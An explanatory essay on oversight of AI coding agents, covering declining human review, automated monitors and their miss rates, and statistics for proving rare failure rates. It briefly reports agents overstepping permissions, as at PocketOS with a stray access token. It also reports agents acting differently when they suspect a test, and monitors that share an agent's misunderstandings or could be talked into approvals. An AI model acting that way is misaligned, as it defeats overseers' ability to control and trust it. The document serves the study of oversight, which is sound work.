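Anthropic also examined about a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the AI model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when no one was involved. Approving each step becomes less practical as a task gets longer, so people may be least involved when the agent's work is hardest to follow.

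Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, so later checking could still have helped with most mistakes. But 0.8% of this sample is about 8,000 actions.

### Watching while the agent works

Experienced users of Claude Code interrupted it more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action before it happens to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". Their interruption rate is nearly double that of new users, but they still leave more than nine in ten turns uninterrupted.

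Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of how many failures people catch. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, the user had received enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves.

An agent that doesn't stop for permission may also do more in each turn. If experienced users' turns contained twice as many actions as new users' turns, interrupting 9% of those turns would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action than new users' 5%. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more guidance. The figures are good evidence that experienced users still watch agents to some extent, but these users could be missing a larger share of failures than new users do.

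The longest turns have grown, leaving people with more to watch. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. In the studies Bainbridge cited, people could keep their attention on a quiet display for only half an hour. The increase was gradual, with no jumps when new models came out, so users' growing trust or ambition may have contributed. The median turn lasts only about 45 seconds.

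Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and on the most complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. These questions reduce the need to watch for problems the agent recognises, but they don't help when it is confidently wrong.

Evidence also suggests that people remain closely involved in difficult work. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) examined tasks that OpenAI's researchers gave to coding agents. Of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, over half involved at least one human intervention. Researchers were still intervening even though the agents' success rates had generally risen since January.

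That figure comes from tasks on which agents still often need help. People have good reason to watch those tasks, but they could be checking easier ones less. The figure also covers only successful tasks, so it excludes any that failed because nobody stepped in. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Even if researchers had spent all their working time watching agents, one at a time, they would have seen less than a third of that work.

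### Review after the work is done

The most detailed evidence on later review comes from a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling programmers' output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 proposed code changes from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer submitted 2.09 times as many changes a month as in early 2025. More developers were also active, so the company's total rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing changes rose only 1.5-fold.

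People reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and reviewers wrote comments on 21% of changes, down from 39%. The rough estimates below combine these shares with the growth in volume and assume that all the figures have the same starting point.

| For every 100 changes in early 2025 | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved without a comment | 50 | 145 |
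| Not reviewed by a person | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

Reviewers commented on more changes than before, but the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. A reviewer may read a change carefully and approve it without commenting, so the table shows how much visible reviewing people did and only suggests how well they did it.

Despite this, the share of changes that undid an earlier one (reverts) stayed roughly flat. The share of proposed changes that developers merged into the company's code fell gradually from 91% to 85%. He and his colleagues see no sign of a sudden drop in quality, and that seems right, because reverts would probably have risen if lighter review had let through many more faults that quickly caused trouble.

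Reverts, like other records of failures, include only faults that somebody noticed. People who read less code may well find fewer of its faults, so a flat revert rate can't show that the miss rate stayed the same. The revert rate could also be flat because the agents made fewer mistakes, or because automated reviewers caught what people missed.

He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same part of the company's code than a new feature. Yet they estimate that bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold with AI, compared with 1.8-fold for all changes. They could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones, and the short-term measures would not capture faults that surface after months.

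### What reading the result can miss

Reading the finished result is usually the quickest check, but it can miss failures that are visible in the agent's steps. *The Oversight Fallacy*, by Passi and Singh, describes fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group, but it used one fly to represent all of them.

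That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer was accurate enough to pass. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. With different flies, the same method could have produced a wrong answer that looked just as convincing.

Reading an agent's steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that was asked which two American cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Few people would read all of that to check the answer.

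A well-chosen check can be much faster. To check an agent's analysis of a walking fly's movements, the laboratory's lead researcher looked at a graph of the fly's left and right front legs, which should move alternately. If they didn't, something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis. So spending less time on review doesn't always mean missing more failures. But the graph could still look plausible if every label were attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen when an agent moves data between two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one.

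Passi and Singh also argue that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. Their fieldwork gives examples of faults that are hard to notice, but they did not test whether the researchers noticed fewer of them as agents improved.

### Trust or lack of time?

People may check an agent's work less because they trust the agent, or because it produces more than they have time to read. Only trust results directly from the agent's reliability. An agent that wrote three times as much code would overload its reviewers even if it failed as often as before. Reliability can add to the overload indirectly, since people use a better agent more, but the remedy is to give reviewers more time or less to review.

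Lack of time explains much of what happened at the company He and colleagues studied. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout the study, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done a fixed amount of careful reviewing and approved more changes without it. After the researchers accounted for author, month and size, AI-written changes were no less likely than others to get a human review, and they received about 9% more comments. If reviewers had relaxed because they trusted AI, they would probably have given its changes less attention. However, late in the study the company began sending some changes through automatic review and approval, which suggests its managers trusted AI to do some of the checking.

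Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, compared changes to AI-related code in early 2024 with changes from late 2025 to mid-2026, excluding accounts that automatically submitted huge numbers of changes. People continued to review about 80% of changes with no detectable AI involvement, but they wrote far fewer comments per thousand lines. By June 2026, the comment rate had fallen to 36% of its early-2024 level for AI-written changes and to 46% for the others.

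The median regular contributor was by then submitting 2.8 times as much code. If reviewers had written the same total number of comments, the rate per line would have fallen to about 35% of its earlier level, close to what the researchers found. The comparison is rough because the growth figure is a median across contributors, while the comment rates cover all reviewed changes. Some of the changes with no detectable AI involvement were probably AI-written too, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

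*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source changes made by a person with AI were closed without any explicit review. Among these AI-assisted changes, those from people with little responsibility for the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The pattern was reversed for changes made without AI. Lack of time alone doesn't readily explain why reviewers would look less closely at outsiders' work when AI had helped write it. They may have trusted the AI, or outsiders may have used it for simpler changes.

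Some AI researchers seem to be reading less code both because models have improved and because they are short of time. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who says he barely looks at raw code any more and that researchers are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who posts under the name roon, says people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. This timing suggests that better models led people to read less. But roon also says people now have no real choice but to ask one copy of the model to read another's output, which sounds more like a shortage of time.

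The two causes can also reinforce each other, because people with too much to read must skip some of it, and they will tend to skip what they trust. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time, but people take them only if they trust the plan or the tests.

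American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* reports a survey of 230 American bank professionals by the information company Wolters Kluwer. When asked which human factor posed the greatest risk to their AI safety, 34% chose reviewers' tendency to defer to the AI, the most common answer. The survey shows that people in the industry worry about this tendency, but it doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors.

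No published study appears to have linked an agent's measured reliability to the share of its failures that users miss. The closest evidence is from Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

That decline of 39% may mean only that the agent needed less help. If its success rate had risen from 30% to 60%, for example, its failure rate would have fallen by 43%, from 70% to 40%. People who caught the same share of failures as before would then have intervened about 43% less often. If success had risen from 10% to 20%, failures would have fallen by only 11%, and the same decline in interventions would look more like reduced vigilance. Anthropic does not report the success rates. The intervention figure also covers all sessions rather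 than just the hardest tasks, and Claude judged which tasks had succeeded.

### Automated monitors

Developers are handing some of the checking to other AI models. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model examines actions that could do real damage and blocks those that the user doesn't seem to have authorised. The agent can read files and edit the project it is working on without this check. In Anthropic's tests, the checking model missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something dangerous that its user had not asked for. It also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go.

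The 17% amounts to about nine of the 52 actions, so the true miss rate for such actions could be roughly 9% to 30%. An employee had refused each action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore left out actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a monitor to catch.

The monitor could catch more, but only by blocking more legitimate work. It first applies a quick filter, then checks the flagged actions more closely. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With the second check, the monitor blocks 0.4% of ordinary actions.

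OpenAI describes a similar compromise for its automated code reviewer, which should report a possible fault only if the expected benefit is positive:

benefit = P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose the reviewer is 20% sure of a fault, checking it would cost $10 of a programmer's time, and a false alarm does another $20 of damage. If fixing a real fault would save $100, the expected benefit of a warning is −$6, so the reviewer should not give one. If fixing it would save $10,000, the expected benefit is nearly $2,000. Unless the reviewer considers how much damage a fault could do as well as how likely it is, it will leave out uncertain warnings about serious faults.

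A monitor that misses 17% of dangerous actions may be better or worse than a user's own checks, depending on how careful the user is. Anthropic calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise skip permission requests, but arguably a step backwards for those who read each request carefully. It says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure. Someone who approves every request misses all the dangerous actions at the approval stage, but nobody has measured how many a careful user misses.

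Monitors like this already handle much of the approval inside OpenAI. OpenAI reports that its coding agent, Codex, stops for human approval about 200 times less often in Auto-review mode than with manual approval. Most actions run in a restricted environment without any approval, and the monitor approves about 99% of the rest. OpenAI says the monitor still catches "many" of the actions people would want to stop, but "many" is too vague to compare with Anthropic's 17%.

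Unlike a person, an automated monitor doesn't get bored. But it can still miss a larger share of failures as the agent improves, if the remaining failures are the ones the monitor is worst at recognising.

A monitor and an agent are more likely to make the same mistake when they are closely related. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, 2025) explains that OpenAI's code reviewer checks all the company's internal code changes, and that the model that writes code and the one that reviews it are part of the same Codex model. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its monitor so that the agent can't talk the monitor into approving something, but both can still misunderstand the same instruction. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. An overeager agent makes much the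 same mistake when it takes a vague request as permission.

Suppose half of an agent's faults come from misunderstandings that its monitor shares. If the monitor misses all of those and 10% of the others, it misses 55% of the agent's faults. A test that used only faults planted by people could still measure a miss rate of 10%.

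## How much testing would show that failures are rare enough?

An agent would have to complete about 30,000 test runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs. The supervisor in the earlier example should stop checking only when the failure rate is below 1 in 9,000, and a user who has seen 2,000 actions without a failure can't know that it is. An agent that fails once in 1,000 actions would still complete 2,000 without a failure about 14% of the time.

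### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails with the same probability p on every run, and the result of one run has no effect on the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean record would be only 5% likely, testers solve

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

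p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs the result is 1%, and after 30,000 it is 1 in 10,000.

The result is an upper bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the test results at the stated level of confidence. The true rate may be far lower. At 95% confidence, an agent with a failure rate above the bound would pass the test less than 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. If a company tested 1,000 agents that all failed slightly more than once in 10,000 runs, nearly 50 would pass even though none of them was good enough.

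If the agent fails during the test, the test has to include more runs. After one failure, testers look for the failure rate that would give only a 5% chance of one failure or none in n runs, which is about 4.74/n. Testers would need the following numbers of runs to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000.

| Failures during the test | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
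| 3 | 77,500 |

Testers have to choose a row before they start. If they extend the test whenever a failure occurs, a bad agent gets several chances to pass. A good agent can also be unlucky, since one that fails once in 100,000 runs on average has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000.

### One failure in a billion hours

Engineers faced this problem when computers began to control aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss a requirement that critical equipment on airliners cause less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, a test would need 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single unit. The requirement is strict, but in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, a system that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure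 over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli used an even stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. They calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear if testers ran one unit, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 at once.

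Fixing faults during the test brings diminishing returns, because the faults that show up most often are fixed first. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a military-style command and control system that its developers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. They also cite large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a cautious tester has to restart the count of failure-free hours after each one.

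Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), applied the same reasoning to driverless cars for the research organisation RAND. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they found that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show a rate below 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the American average. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to drive that far. The 56.7 million driverless miles in Waymo's study are about a fifth of the required distance.

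To measure the death rate to within about 20%, rather than just show that it is below a limit, the same hundred cars would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. A participant in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, asked why anyone would use only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour on 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. But 100,000 cars in daily use would be more than a trial fleet, and the test would put other road users at risk.

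An agent's developer can safely run thousands of copies at once, as long as the copies have no access to real systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly wrote that cheap computing had made much longer simulated tests of ordinary software possible. The main doubts, they wrote, were now whether the simulation was realistic and whether the judgement of each result could be trusted.

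Judging the results of an agent's test could take longer than running it. At five minutes a run, a person would need 2,500 hours to examine 30,000 runs. Examiners can also miss failures, as any other reviewer can. If they miss a share m, a clean record shows only that the failure rate is below

3 / (n(1 − m)).

If they miss half of all failures, 30,000 apparently clean runs show a rate below 1 in 5,000.

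### How aviation does without such tests

Manufacturers calculate the failure rate of aircraft hardware from the failure rates of its parts. Suppose three computers vote on each output and each gives a wrong answer once in a million times. The voted output is wrong only if at least two computers fail together, which happens about three times in a trillion if they fail independently. Engineers can calculate this rate by measuring how often each computer fails, without observing a joint failure. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical breakdowns if the computers have separate housings and power supplies.

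Littlewood and Strigini reject the assumption that failures caused by software mistakes are independent. They cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so if one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. For the same reason, a developer who multiplies an agent's failure rate by its AI monitor's average miss rate will underestimate how often both go wrong if the agent and monitor share misunderstandings.

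The billion-hour requirement excludes software faults. The guidelines for aircraft software set no numerical failure rate, on the grounds that no available method can estimate one with enough confidence. They prescribe good development practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that such practice and documentation are weaker evidence than the risk calls for. The safety record of aircraft with computerised flight controls suggests that the approach can work, but gathering that evidence took decades of flights.

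British nuclear guidelines dealt with the problem by limiting how much a plant could depend on software. A safety assessment could not assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, whatever evidence the developer had. A plant that needed a lower failure rate also had to have a separate safety mechanism.

Some of these methods suit a learned system better than others. Aircraft designers change a trusted design a little at a time, whereas retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. Engineers can review or prove properties of the ordinary software around a model, such as its permission system, but they have no comparable way to prove that the model itself will behave correctly. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make this distinction for driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, where they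 note that a simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop may not need machine learning, in which case engineers can verify it by conventional methods.

The nuclear approach applies best to AI agents. Suppose a company wants an agent to delete live data less than once in 10 million runs. Showing this directly would take 30 million runs without such a deletion. The company could instead show that the agent attempts one less than once in 10,000 runs, and that a separate permission system lets through fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. If the agent made no attempts in 30,000 runs and the permission system blocked all 3,000 attempts in a separate test, the company could be at least 90% confident that both limits hold.

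The 3,000 attempts would have to resemble what the agent really does. A test of ordinary deletion commands would not have covered the stray access token that the agent used at PocketOS. Unlike a broken computer part, an agent trying to finish a task may look for a way around the backup.

### Why 30,000 clean runs may not be enough

The rule of three assumes that every run adds new information. Suppose testers give an agent 300 tasks, repeat each one 100 times, and see no failures. If the agent either always succeeds at a task or always fails it, the repetitions add nothing, and the 30,000 runs show only that it fails on less than 1 in 100 tasks. Rabanser and colleagues found that real agents are less consistent than that, so repetitions have some value, but 30,000 different tasks would be much better evidence.

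The tests also have to include each kind of task about as often as it comes up in real use. Suppose 1% of real jobs involve mismatched login credentials, and the agent does something destructive in a tenth of those. Its failure rate from these jobs alone is then 1 in 1,000. If no test task includes mismatched credentials, the agent could pass any number of tests without this failure showing up. Littlewood and Strigini warned that nobody knew how to use a program's reliability in one environment to predict its reliability in another. Agents do a wider range of work than the programs Littlewood and Strigini had in mind, and users keep finding new uses for agents.

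Testing has to finish before the model is out of date. Anthropic's main models of 2026 came a month or two apart. A developer can test each one by running many copies in parallel, but a user who relies on personal experience cannot see enough cases in that time. The programmer in the opening example, whose agent makes 100 changes a week, would need nearly six years to see 30,000 of them. New instructions, tools or permissions can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

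Finally, an agent may behave better when it recognises a test. In about 29% of transcripts, Mythos Preview seemed to consider that it might be in one. If testers discarded that share of 30,000 clean runs, the remaining 21,300 would still show a failure rate below 1 in 7,100. But this correction works only if testers can identify every run in which the agent was suspicious. If an agent could always tell tests from real work, more tests would reveal nothing about how it behaves outside them.

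### Tests of AI agents so far

Researchers have begun to apply such formulas to AI systems, but mostly to failure rates of a few per cent. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests learned control policies in simulation, calculates that 45 runs without a failure are enough to show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, or 132 runs with three failures. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) examines a system that saves computing time by stopping agents' runs when they seem bound to fail. The researchers would need about 299 successful runs to certify that the system spares at least 99% of the runs that would have succeeded. With 114, they could certify about 97.4%.

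Even comparing fairly common outcomes can take many runs. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) looks at what an agent should do after something goes wrong. The options' success rates typically differ by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Certifying the best option would then take hundreds or thousands of runs per option, which the paper describes as far beyond current evaluation budgets.

Developers also use clean records, in this case tests where the model never succeeds, to argue that a model is too weak to do something dangerous. One method divides a dangerous task into steps and starts the agent at each step separately. In a 2024 study, Phuong and colleagues gave two Gemini models ten attempts at each of four steps, and both models failed every time.

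Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* that forty failed attempts at the whole task would show, with 97.5% confidence, only that the success rate is below 8.8%. Forty failures spread over the four steps can set a much lower limit, because an agent has to pass all four to succeed. In the worst case consistent with those failures, the agent has an 8.8% chance of passing each step, so its chance of passing all four without interruption is 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

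How reassuring this is depends on whether the agent keeps its progress when a real attempt fails. If it has to start again from the beginning each time, the record shows that it has less than a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 attempts, counting each try at a step as one attempt. If it keeps its progress, the record shows this for only ten attempts. An agent that can save its work and try again is therefore much more dangerous than one that cannot, even if both have the same test record.

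The multiplication also assumes that the agent's chance of passing each step is never higher than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. If one hidden condition, such as an unusually helpful tool, would let the agent pass every step, the true risk could be far higher. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests do not check this assumption. They also cite a finding by Højmark and colleagues that step-by-step estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

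### Adding evidence from before the test

Assessors usually have other evidence about a system besides clean runs. Bayesian statistics combines the runs with a prior, which describes how likely each possible failure rate seemed before the test. But when failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the exact prior, and nobody can justify one in full detail. Zhao, Salako, Strigini, Bishop and others have therefore developed conservative Bayesian methods, in which the assessor specifies only a few facts about the prior and the calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits them.

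In the version by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor has to supply a target failure rate ε, the confidence θ that the system already meets it, and the lowest failure rate that is realistically possible. Suppose the assessor wants to claim that the true rate is below some less demanding limit b. After n clean runs, the assessor's confidence in that claim is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

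Under the least favourable prior, a good system only just meets the target and a bad one only just exceeds the limit, because these two cases are the hardest to tell apart. For example, an assessor might want to be 95% confident that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 runs, when its developer aimed for once in 100,000. The number of runs needed without a failure depends on how confident the assessor is that the developer met that target.

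| Confidence before the test | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 80% | 17,300 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 50% confident that failures are rare enough needs slightly more runs than the rule of three requires. One who starts at 90% needs about a quarter as many, and one who starts at 95% needs none because they already have the required confidence.

A single failure can cancel the reduction in testing that comes from using a prior. This effect depends on the lowest possible failure rate, because a failure is most surprising if a good system would almost never fail. If that lowest rate is one in a million, an assessor who started at 90% and then saw one failure would need about 54,000 runs, more than the 47,400 calculated without a prior.

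The hard part is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, verification of a simple safety subsystem, or the record of similar systems built in the same way. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for using such a record. If all of a developer's previous n products met the target and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would therefore give 90%. But showing that each of those eight models failed less than once in 100,000 runs would have required 300,000 clean runs of each. The ninth model would also have to be similar enough to the others for their record to be relevant.

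These methods can relax some of the other assumptions if the assessor supplies more information. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) allows for dependent runs by including the chance that a run fails if the previous one did. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to new versions of a system, so that some of the old version's record can count if the assessor has reason to think the new version is no worse.

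Even a cautious calculation can mislead if the failure records lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that show when a safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm. They found that conclusions from such records can be dangerously optimistic even when assessors try to be conservative. A log of an agent's failures that doesn't distinguish needless refusals from deleted files could cause the same problem.

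Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to introduce driverless cars in stages and let each stage supply evidence for the next. A formula from Littlewood and Strigini gives an idea of how large the stages should be. If nothing is known beforehand and a system has completed n runs without a failure, the chance that it will complete another t is

n / (n + t).

After 10,000 clean runs, an agent has a 91% chance of completing the next 1,000 without a failure, a 50% chance of completing the next 10,000, and a 9% chance of completing the next 100,000. A company that expands an agent's use tenfold after a faultless trial should therefore expect failures.

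Introducing an agent in stages works only if people would notice a failure at each stage. If reviewers check less carefully as the agent's record grows, the record can stay clean because nobody is catching the failures, and the company will take the clean record as a reason to expand the agent's use.

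## How can rare failures be estimated when few are seen?

Because records omit the failures nobody noticed, they understate how often an agent fails:

recorded failures = N × p × (1 − m).

Suppose the agent fails 100 times in 100,000 actions. If its reviewers miss 20% of the failures, they record 80. If they relax and miss 60%, they record 40, and the agent seems to have become twice as reliable even though it hasn't changed.

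Dividing the number of recorded failures by the share that reviewers catch corrects for the failures they miss. If reviewers catch 80% of failures and record 80, or catch 40% and record 40, the estimate is 100 either way. But someone has to measure that share separately, and keep measuring it because it can change.

### Three ways to count what reviewers miss

Seeding an agent's work with known failures directly measures the share that reviewers catch. Suppose a company hides 50 failures among an agent's changes and reviewers catch 30, or 60%. If they also found 12 natural failures, there were probably about 20, of which they missed eight. With only 50 seeded failures, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 74%, which alone would put the number of natural failures between 16 and 26.

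The calculation underestimates how many failures were missed if the seeded failures are easier to spot than natural ones. If reviewers catch 60% of the seeded failures but only 30% of the natural ones, the 12 natural failures they caught were out of 40, and they missed 28. Seeding also makes failures more common, which can make people more alert, as it did in Wolfe and colleagues' visual searches. The miss rate may therefore rise again when the company stops seeding failures or stops paying reviewers to catch them.

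A company can avoid inventing failures by having two people review the same work independently. Suppose one finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and ten are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's failures, so the second reviewer's 15 are probably about half of all the failures there were. That makes 30:

total ≈ (found by first × found by second) / found by both = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30.

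Together they found 25, so about five remain unseen. With numbers this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about seven in either direction.

This method gives too low an estimate if the reviewers have the same blind spots. If there were another 30 failures that neither could recognise, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 30, half the true number. Two copies of the same AI model would be a poor choice of reviewers, as would two people who can read each other's comments. Reviewers who look for different things make the estimate too high. If one concentrates on security and the other on speed, their lists might have only two failures in common, and the estimate would be 150.

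In a random audit, an auditor picks a random sample of the actions that the usual reviewers accepted and independently examines each one in depth, for example by rerunning the code and reading every step the agent took. This soon finds common failures, but finding rare ones takes a lot of work. In the opening example, reviewers who miss 60% of failures leave 60 among almost 100,000 accepted actions. An audit of 1,000 of those actions has a 55% chance of finding no failures. If it finds none, the rule of three shows only that there are probably fewer than 300 failures among all the accepted actions.

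The auditor would have to examine nearly 17,000 actions to find about ten failures. At half an hour each, that would take one person more than four years, and the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of two. The auditor can also miss failures, especially if the log looks normal or the evidence is gone.

Auditors can save time by concentrating on risky actions. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 actions delete or overwrite data, and these contain half of the 60 uncaught failures. The auditor examines all 2,000 and finds 30 failures, then examines a random 1,000 of the other 98,000. Each failure found in this sample counts as 98, because the auditor examined only one in 98 of those actions. The auditor has a 74% chance of finding none in the sample, which gives a total estimate of 30. Finding one gives an estimate of 128. The estimates would average 60 over many audits, but no single audit can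 produce one close to 60.

### Projected threats at airports

Many airports seed failures into baggage screeners' work with threat image projection, a system that adds an X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button and immediately learns whether it was a projection. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million projections seen by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The airport aimed to project a threat onto 2.9% of bags.

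The researchers compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners whose catch rate for projections was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so projections can help an airport identify its better screeners.

They are a worse guide to how much screeners miss. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests, but a larger share of the projections, about 90% in the later years. Suppose screeners catch 79 out of 100 real threats. If the airport assumes they catch 90%, it will infer 88 threats and think nine got through, when 21 did. The gap may partly reflect which items the covert testers carried and how they hid them. But some projections were probably too easy to spot. In an earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third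 of such images looked unrealistic.

Screeners also caught more projections over the years. They may have become more skilled or come to recognise the images, since the airport promised to replace at least a tenth each year, which allowed most to be reused. Buser and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. A company that keeps reusing the same seeded failures could likewise think its staff are vigilant when they are only recognising failures they have seen before.

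As scores rose towards the maximum, screeners became harder to tell apart. In the first six months, 93 projections per screener were enough for 70% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people. In the last six months, it took 189, and reaching 90% would have taken 728, more than any screener saw. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* also recommends pooling a lot of data and using a large, representative library of threats. A programmer who meets one seeded failure a week would need almost two years to see 93, so a company may be able to measure a whole team's miss rate but not each programmer's.

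Buser and colleagues advise airports to keep running covert tests as well. If projections are the only threats screeners see, they may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no projection. Similarly, someone reviewing an agent's work could flag a real fault, learn that it was not seeded, and wrongly assume the work is sound.

### Making a model fail more often

The auditor who examines risky actions more often and weights the results is using a simple form of importance sampling. Researchers can apply the same idea to an AI model before anyone uses it. They alter the model or its inputs so that a particular failure becomes common, then give each failure less weight to make up for it. If P(x) is the probability of a case x under normal conditions and Q(x) is its probability after the alteration, the estimate from n samples is

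failure rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x) / Q(x) over the samples that fail.

Suppose a failure normally has a one-in-a-million chance, and a one-in-ten chance after the alteration. Each failure then counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, the ratio of the two chances. A thousand samples will contain about 100 failures, which add up to 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 samples gives the original chance of one in a million. Without the alteration, it would take a million samples on average to see one failure.

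In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this on three small language models. They fed the models random inputs, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and estimated how often a model would choose a particular next token (a word or part of a word). To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs to estimate them.

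One importance sampling method adjusts the probability of each input token separately. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that make the target output more likely. A different kind of method doesn't need to find any failures. It splits the model's internal activity on each input into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs, which turns 65,000 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The artificial samples are realistic only if the two parts vary independently.

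Wu and Hilton report squared errors on a logarithmic scale. Converted into factors, the typical errors are as follows.

| Method | One-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Same best guess for every token | 13 | 14 |
| Recombining internal activity | 7 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, tokens adjusted separately | 4 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 6 | 5 |

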